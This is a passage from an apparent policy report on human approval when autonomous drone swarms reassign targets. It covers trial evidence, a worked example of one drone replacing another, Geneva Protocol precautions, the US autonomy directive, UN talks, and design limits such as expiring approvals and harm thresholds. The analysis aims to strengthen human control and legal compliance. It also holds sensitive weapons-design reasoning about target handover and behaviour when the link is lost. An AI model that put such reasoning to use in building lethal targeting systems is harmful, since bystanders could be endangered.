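| Auterion, Hawaii (exercise) | Operator | Unclear | The vehicles, on camera | Unclear |
| Auterion, Florida (live-fire test) | Probably operator | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swarmer (combat) | Operator | Drones decide order and timing | The scout's view | Drones decide the timing |
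| Pasika (combat) | Operator | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ALMA (test) | Software, within limits people set | Only one drone | No approval during the run | Probably, if the ranking updates in flight |

These accounts are good evidence that the roles exist. Operators have marked each drone's aim point by hand, and in combat they have chosen a target and left the timing to the drones. In the two Ukrainian systems a person still picks the target, so the reported combat use is more cautious than some of the advertising. The accounts are much weaker evidence of what happens between approval and impact. Auterion says that when a drone is lost under Nemyx, another takes over its target, but no description of its trials covers whether this happened or whether the operator would have known.

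The published trial results are weak evidence of how well human oversight works. Three hits out of three in Florida are statistically compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a system that fails up to 63 per cent of the time, and companies have an incentive to publicise successful trials. Even a thousand hits would not measure the operator's judgement unless the targets included some that the operator should refuse. The published accounts of Auterion's trials mention no such target.

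Armies could collect the missing numbers without new technology. For each trial, they could record how many targets and pairings the software proposed, how many the operator changed or refused, which of those decisions later proved wrong, and how often the drones swapped targets after approval. Serving troops already use working swarms in the Crucibles, so placing a friendly vehicle among the targets would take little extra effort and would produce the first correct-rejection rate for a real swarm.

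## Law and doctrine on approvals when a swarm reassigns a target

If the enemy shoots down a drone after the operator has approved a plan, the software may give that drone's target to another drone. Whether the old approval covers the new attack depends on what the operator approved. Neither the laws of war nor military doctrine gives a direct answer.

In the example with two targets, suppose that target 1 is worth 9. The best plan then sends A to target 1 and B and C to target 2, which leaves an expected target value of 3.24. The operator approves it and the drones set off, but the enemy shoots A down on the way. The planner has four options left:

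| Sent to target 1 | Sent to target 2 | Value left, target 1 | Value left, target 2 | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | B, C | 9.00 | 1.44 | 10.44 |
| C | B | 4.50 | 2.40 | **6.90** |
| B | C | 3.60 | 3.60 | 7.20 |
| B, C | none | 1.80 | 6.00 | 7.80 |

The planner moves C to target 1. The operator approved an attack on target 1 and approved the use of C, but never considered C attacking target 1.

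### What changes when C replaces A

With invented figures, the two attacks might compare as follows:

| | A's attack, as approved | C's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the warhead harms people | 5 m | 10 m |
| Chance of destroying the target | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Approach | Over open fields | Over a village |
| Time of impact | Minute 2 | Minute 5 |
| People near the target | 1 per 1,000 m² | 2 per 1,000 m² |
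| Chance that the target is still there | 90% | 77% |

The last row assumes that 5 per cent of such targets drive away each minute.

C's warhead reaches twice as far as A's, so it covers four times the area, about 314 square metres instead of 79. There are also twice as many people per square metre, so the expected number of people within range rises from 0.08 to 0.63. The target value that the attack can expect to destroy falls from 7.2 to 4.5, or lower if the planner's 0.5 does not account for the target leaving. An operator who accepted the risk to bystanders from A might well refuse it for C. But if C carried the same warhead as A along the same route and arrived ten seconds later than A would have, asking the operator again would achieve little.

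Moving C to a target nobody has approved is a bigger change. Suppose C finds target 1 gone and the planner sends it to target 3, a similar vehicle parked nearby. Nobody has judged whether target 3 is military, who is near it or whether it is worth attacking.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If target 1 drives behind a barn and a similar vehicle comes out the other side, the tracking software may label that vehicle "target 1". The log would then show that C replaced another drone on an approved target, even though C attacked a vehicle that no person chose.

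### Weapons that hand over targets

The Straits Times article cited earlier describes two weapons that already coordinate in this way. One is Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago. When a crew fires a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. This stops the missiles from all attacking the same target, but the article does not describe one Brimstone replacing another that has failed.

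A Russian V2U drone takes over the target of the drone ahead of it if that drone fails. Each V2U has wings of a different colour, which lets the others recognise its place in the queue. If a red drone has the first target and the orange drone behind it sees it miss, the orange drone attacks that target. But a drone that merely loses sight of the one ahead may also move up a place, and the drones behind it may then do the same. With red, orange and yellow drones and three targets, orange would presumably attack target 1 as well as red, yellow would attack target 2, and no drone would attack target 3.

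The article gives no source for either description, so the details are uncertain. It also leaves unclear whether the priorities rank particular vehicles a person picked or only types of vehicle. If a person picked the vehicles, a V2U that attacks out of turn still attacks one of them, but if the ranking covers only types, the drone chooses the object itself, with or without a handover.

The similar claim for Auterion's Nemyx, mentioned earlier, comes from the head of the company that sells it. The European missile maker MBDA has a concept, Orchestrike, for weapons that hand over targets. A manufacturer's concept is evidence of what the industry hopes to build, but little evidence of what works. None of these accounts includes a step in which the operator confirms the handover.

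### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists precautions for people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and they must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

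The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty does not specify who must do this, but the most sensible reading is that the duty falls on anyone who can still stop the attack.

A drone and its warhead are a means of attack, so Article 57 applies to the choice of drone, although it does not mention approvals. Suppose B carries the same small warhead as A and could reach target 1 as soon as C, and there are no civilians near target 2. Sending B instead of C would leave 0.3 more target value intact but reduce the number of people within range from 0.63 to 0.16. A commander who knew this might have a legal duty to send B. The planner would still send C, because its formula has no term for civilians.

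Whether C's move needs a new decision depends on what counts as "an attack". The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which could mean the whole mission against both targets or each drone's strike. If the mission is the attack, the operator has already decided on it and C's move is a detail, but if each strike is an attack, somebody has to decide on C's strike and take the precautions for it.

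If the operator stops watching once the drones have set off, nothing further may "become apparent" to any person. C's camera may record a crowd around the target, but C will continue unless its software recognises the crowd and treats it as a reason to stop. An army could then claim that it never had a reason to cancel because nobody was looking. The duty to do everything feasible counts against this defence, at least when the link works. C takes three minutes longer than A to reach the target, which is enough time for an operator to look at a new picture.

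### The US directive and a clause that disappeared

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its main policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires operators to follow the law of war. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, which select their own targets, as in SIPRI's definition. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though its software may prioritize those targets, time the shot and guide the weapon in.

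Under this definition, the swarm would remain semi-autonomous if C replaced A on target 1, because an operator selected that target. The directive's examples of permitted automation do not include assigning weapons to selected targets, but the list is open-ended. Sending C to target 3 would make the swarm autonomous unless target 3 belonged to a group the operator had selected.

A specific target group is a particular set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 version. He led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, so he had seen the confusion the undefined term caused. Under the definition, an operator who selects the four tanks in a wood has selected each of them, and the drones can divide them up. Choosing "any tank of this model" does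 not select a target in the directive's sense, because a model is not a particular set of objects.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets can require a new review. These officials judge a type of weapon and its intended use, so their approval cannot replace a judgement about the people near a particular target at the time of an attack.

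Both kinds of weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If a weapon cannot, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 version limited only time, and Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way, whereas the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" it.

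In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense issued the most direct rule about lost links, which has since been removed. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, C could have taken over target 1 but not target 3.

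The 2023 version does not contain the clause, so it no longer has an explicit design rule for when the operator can no longer object. A swarm that went after target 3 whenever it lost its link would still fall outside the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, so it would normally need the senior review. The limits on time and area also still apply. A drone without a link cannot obtain more input, so if it cannot keep within those limits, it has to end the engagement.

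The directive may soon change again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text seems to have been published. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite, which suggests more than small corrections. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force.

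The US armed forces' targeting doctrine has already moved towards less frequent approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not published. The revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them. Monitoring a swarm's reassignments is a different job from approving them. The revision also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement can be consistent with the passage on human monitoring, because that passage describes the future of targeting.

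### The Red Cross and the weapons convention

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would limit what autonomous weapons may target. ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting those designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature". A radar or a mortar is military by nature, while an ordinary truck carrying ammunition is a military objective only because of how someone is using it. Under this proposal, an autonomous swarm could not reassign C from a mortar to such a truck, even inside the area its operator had set. The restriction would make a bad reassignment less likely, but it does not settle whether C needs a new approval to attack a mortar with people standing around it.

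States have been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group adopted the consensus report mentioned at the start of this report on 4 September 2026. It contains elements for a possible instrument but leaves the instrument's legal status open. An earlier version from the same group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would allow states to use lethal autonomous weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law, including the rules on precautions. Complying with that text would still leave it uncertain what counts as an attack when a state uses a swarm.

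The group's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" does not specify how long an approval lasts or which weapons it covers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If so, an operator could approve target 3 without knowing that it exists.

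Delegations also disagreed about whether the phrase adds anything to existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the chair moved it from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part with duties specific to these weapons. That placement suggests a separate duty. Turkey took the opposite view of the final report. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate states that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

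The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not resolve this. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

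More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus. Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Guardian and Associated Press reports. So until at least 2028, the answer for C will probably come from existing humanitarian law and each army's own rules.

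### Three views of what an approval covers

An approval could attach to the target, to a single attack, or to a mission with limits. The views give different answers in three situations:

| What happens | Approval covers the target | Approval covers one attack | Approval covers a bounded mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| C replaces A on target 1 | Covered | Needs a new approval | Covered |
| A arrives ten minutes late | Covered | Needs a new approval | Covered until the mission's time limit |
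| C attacks target 3, which nobody picked | Needs a new approval | Needs a new approval | Covered if target 3 is of a permitted type and in the permitted area |

The duty to cancel applies in every cell of the table, so "covered" means only that nobody routinely has to ask the operator again.

The delegation quoted at the start of the report, which thought the essential question was who determines the target, comes close to the first view. So does the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's request that only a human should be able to change the target also fits, since it would stop C from moving to target 3 but would not clearly stop C from replacing A. This view is attractive because the operator decides whether the object is a lawful target, which is the judgement software is worst at, and the drones handle the rest.

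But the lawfulness of an attack depends on more than the target. In the invented figures, target 1 is as much a military target at minute 5 as at minute 2, but eight times as many people are within range. Supporters can answer that somebody must still stop the attack if the harm becomes excessive. That answer works only if a person, or software they have good reason to trust, is checking for excessive harm.

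No state seems to have argued for the second view in its pure form, under which an approval covers one weapon attacking one target at one time. The closest proposal comes from Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He proposes tying a weapon's permission to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission would not carry over automatically if the sensor picture, software version, navigation data or target track changed before the weapon acted. He would not require a person to approve every change, because other means, such as corroboration from an independent source, could also restore the permission.

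The practical problem with the second view is the number of requests. If each of twenty drones changed its target once every two minutes, the operator would have six seconds for each new approval. The experiments described earlier suggest that many people would stop reading the requests. The enemy could also protect a target by jamming the link, because the requests would not arrive.

The third view treats the operator's decision as permission for a mission within limits of time, area and target type. The US rules for autonomous weapons are consistent with this view, and Turkey's reading of the UN text allows it. A small example is the Swedish drone that bombed a target it chose itself, guided by what Amir calls "a human-drawn map". The case for this view is strong in defence against large raids, where requiring separate approvals could lead to deaths, and at sea or in an area that civilians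 have left.

Its weakness is that the operator may not have judged any particular attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The operator then has difficulty weighing the harm to bystanders against the value of the target. Tighter limits on place and time help, because a person can reasonably judge an attack on any tank on an empty ridge in the next five minutes, but not on any tank in a district in the next five hours.

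When A is lost, the first view is the best starting point, because the operator has already identified target 1 and asking again may gain nothing. The view still needs correcting, because an approval based on A's small warhead at minute 2 is poor support for using C's large one at minute 5. The operator could do this when approving the plan, by stating how much the attack may change before the approval lapses.

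### Limits that travel with the drones

An expiry time is the simplest limit. If 5 per cent of targets like target 1 leave each minute, the chance that it is still there falls below 80 per cent after a little over four minutes. An operator who wanted at least an 80 per cent chance would set the approval to expire then, and C, due at minute 5, would need a new one. The limit should apply to the moment of impact. If it applied to the moment of reassignment, the swarm could reassign target 1 to C at minute 3, and C could strike after the approval had expired.

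An expiry time still works when the link fails because each drone carries a clock. C stays on target 2 if that approval is still valid and otherwise breaks off. However, an expiry time does not account for anything that happens before it is reached, such as a school bus arriving at minute 1. Very short expiry times also bring back the problem of too many requests. With twenty drones and four-minute approvals, the operator would have to renew one every 12 seconds.

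A list of permitted substitutes accounts for differences between drones. Before launch, the operator could decide that B may replace A on target 1 but C may not, because of C's warhead. A participant in the drop-out experiment by Ramchurn and colleagues wanted to give this kind of conditional instruction. Each drone can store the list, so it remains available if the link to the operator breaks. In the example, B would move to target 1 and C would stay on target 2, leaving 7.2 of expected target value instead of 6.9. The restriction would make the result worse by 0.3, far less than the 3.54 lost if nobody replaced A.

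But the list cannot cover everything. B's usual route may have become unsafe, or people may have gathered at target 1, which would make any substitute a bad idea.

A limit on estimated harm covers some of these changes. Suppose the operator approves the attack on target 1 provided the expected number of people within range stays below 0.2. A's attack (0.08) and B's (0.16) meet this condition, but C's (0.63) would require renewed consent. The request for consent should show the operator the old and new figures and a current image. The software must compare each new attack with what the operator originally accepted. If it instead allowed a 20 per cent rise over the previous attack each time, five reassignments could multiply the estimated harm by about 2.5 without a new request.

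Without a link, a drone should treat a missing answer as a refusal. This follows the US directive's rule that a weapon outside its limits must end the engagement or obtain more input. But the harm limit works only if the drone's onboard estimate of harm is accurate. If C's camera cannot see the people inside a house next to target 1, the estimate will be too low, and the drone will continue under a permission that should no longer apply. A cautious design would raise the estimate when the view is poor, so that smoke or darkness makes the drone more likely to ask.

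| Limit on the approval | C's behaviour with a working link | C's behaviour without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Expires after four minutes | Asks before attacking target 1 | Stays on target 2 while that approval lasts, otherwise breaks off |
| Only B may replace A | Stays on target 2 | Stays on target 2 |
| Fewer than 0.2 people expected within range | Asks, showing what has changed | Does not attack target 1 |

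Drones can also lose contact with each other. If A is silent only because of jamming and C takes over target 1, both will attack it. By the planner's formula, this barely worsens the plan, leaving 3.30 instead of 3.24. But C would arrive three minutes after A's strike, with the same risk to rescuers as Swarmer's second bomber. A rule for substitutes should therefore require C to look for signs of an earlier strike and hold off if it finds any.

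A separate rule is needed for when a link returns. Oktenli worries about weapons that correctly lose a permission when their data deteriorate but regain it as soon as the data look good again. An enemy could then influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. He proposes reducing permission immediately and restoring it slowly, after good data have persisted for some time, an independent source has confirmed them, or an operator has given fresh input. For C, if an approval lapsed during a minute of jamming, two seconds of contact should not renew it. Testers could check this by interfering with a weapon's sensors and plotting what its software allows it to do. The article describes no such test, so the proposal remains a design argument.

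Oktenli also answers the objection that the enemy will jam constantly to create a safe area. He would let a drone that has lost permission to attack continue to navigate, watch the target, relay data or return to a set place, and would still let it attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. These measures reduce the protection that jamming gives the enemy but don't remove it, because a target that a drone may only watch is safe while the jamming lasts. A commander may reasonably decide in advance to accept weaker evidence for attacking a mortar that is firing on friendly troops than for attacking a parked truck. The drones can store that decision too, as long as a person makes it for each target before the link is lost.
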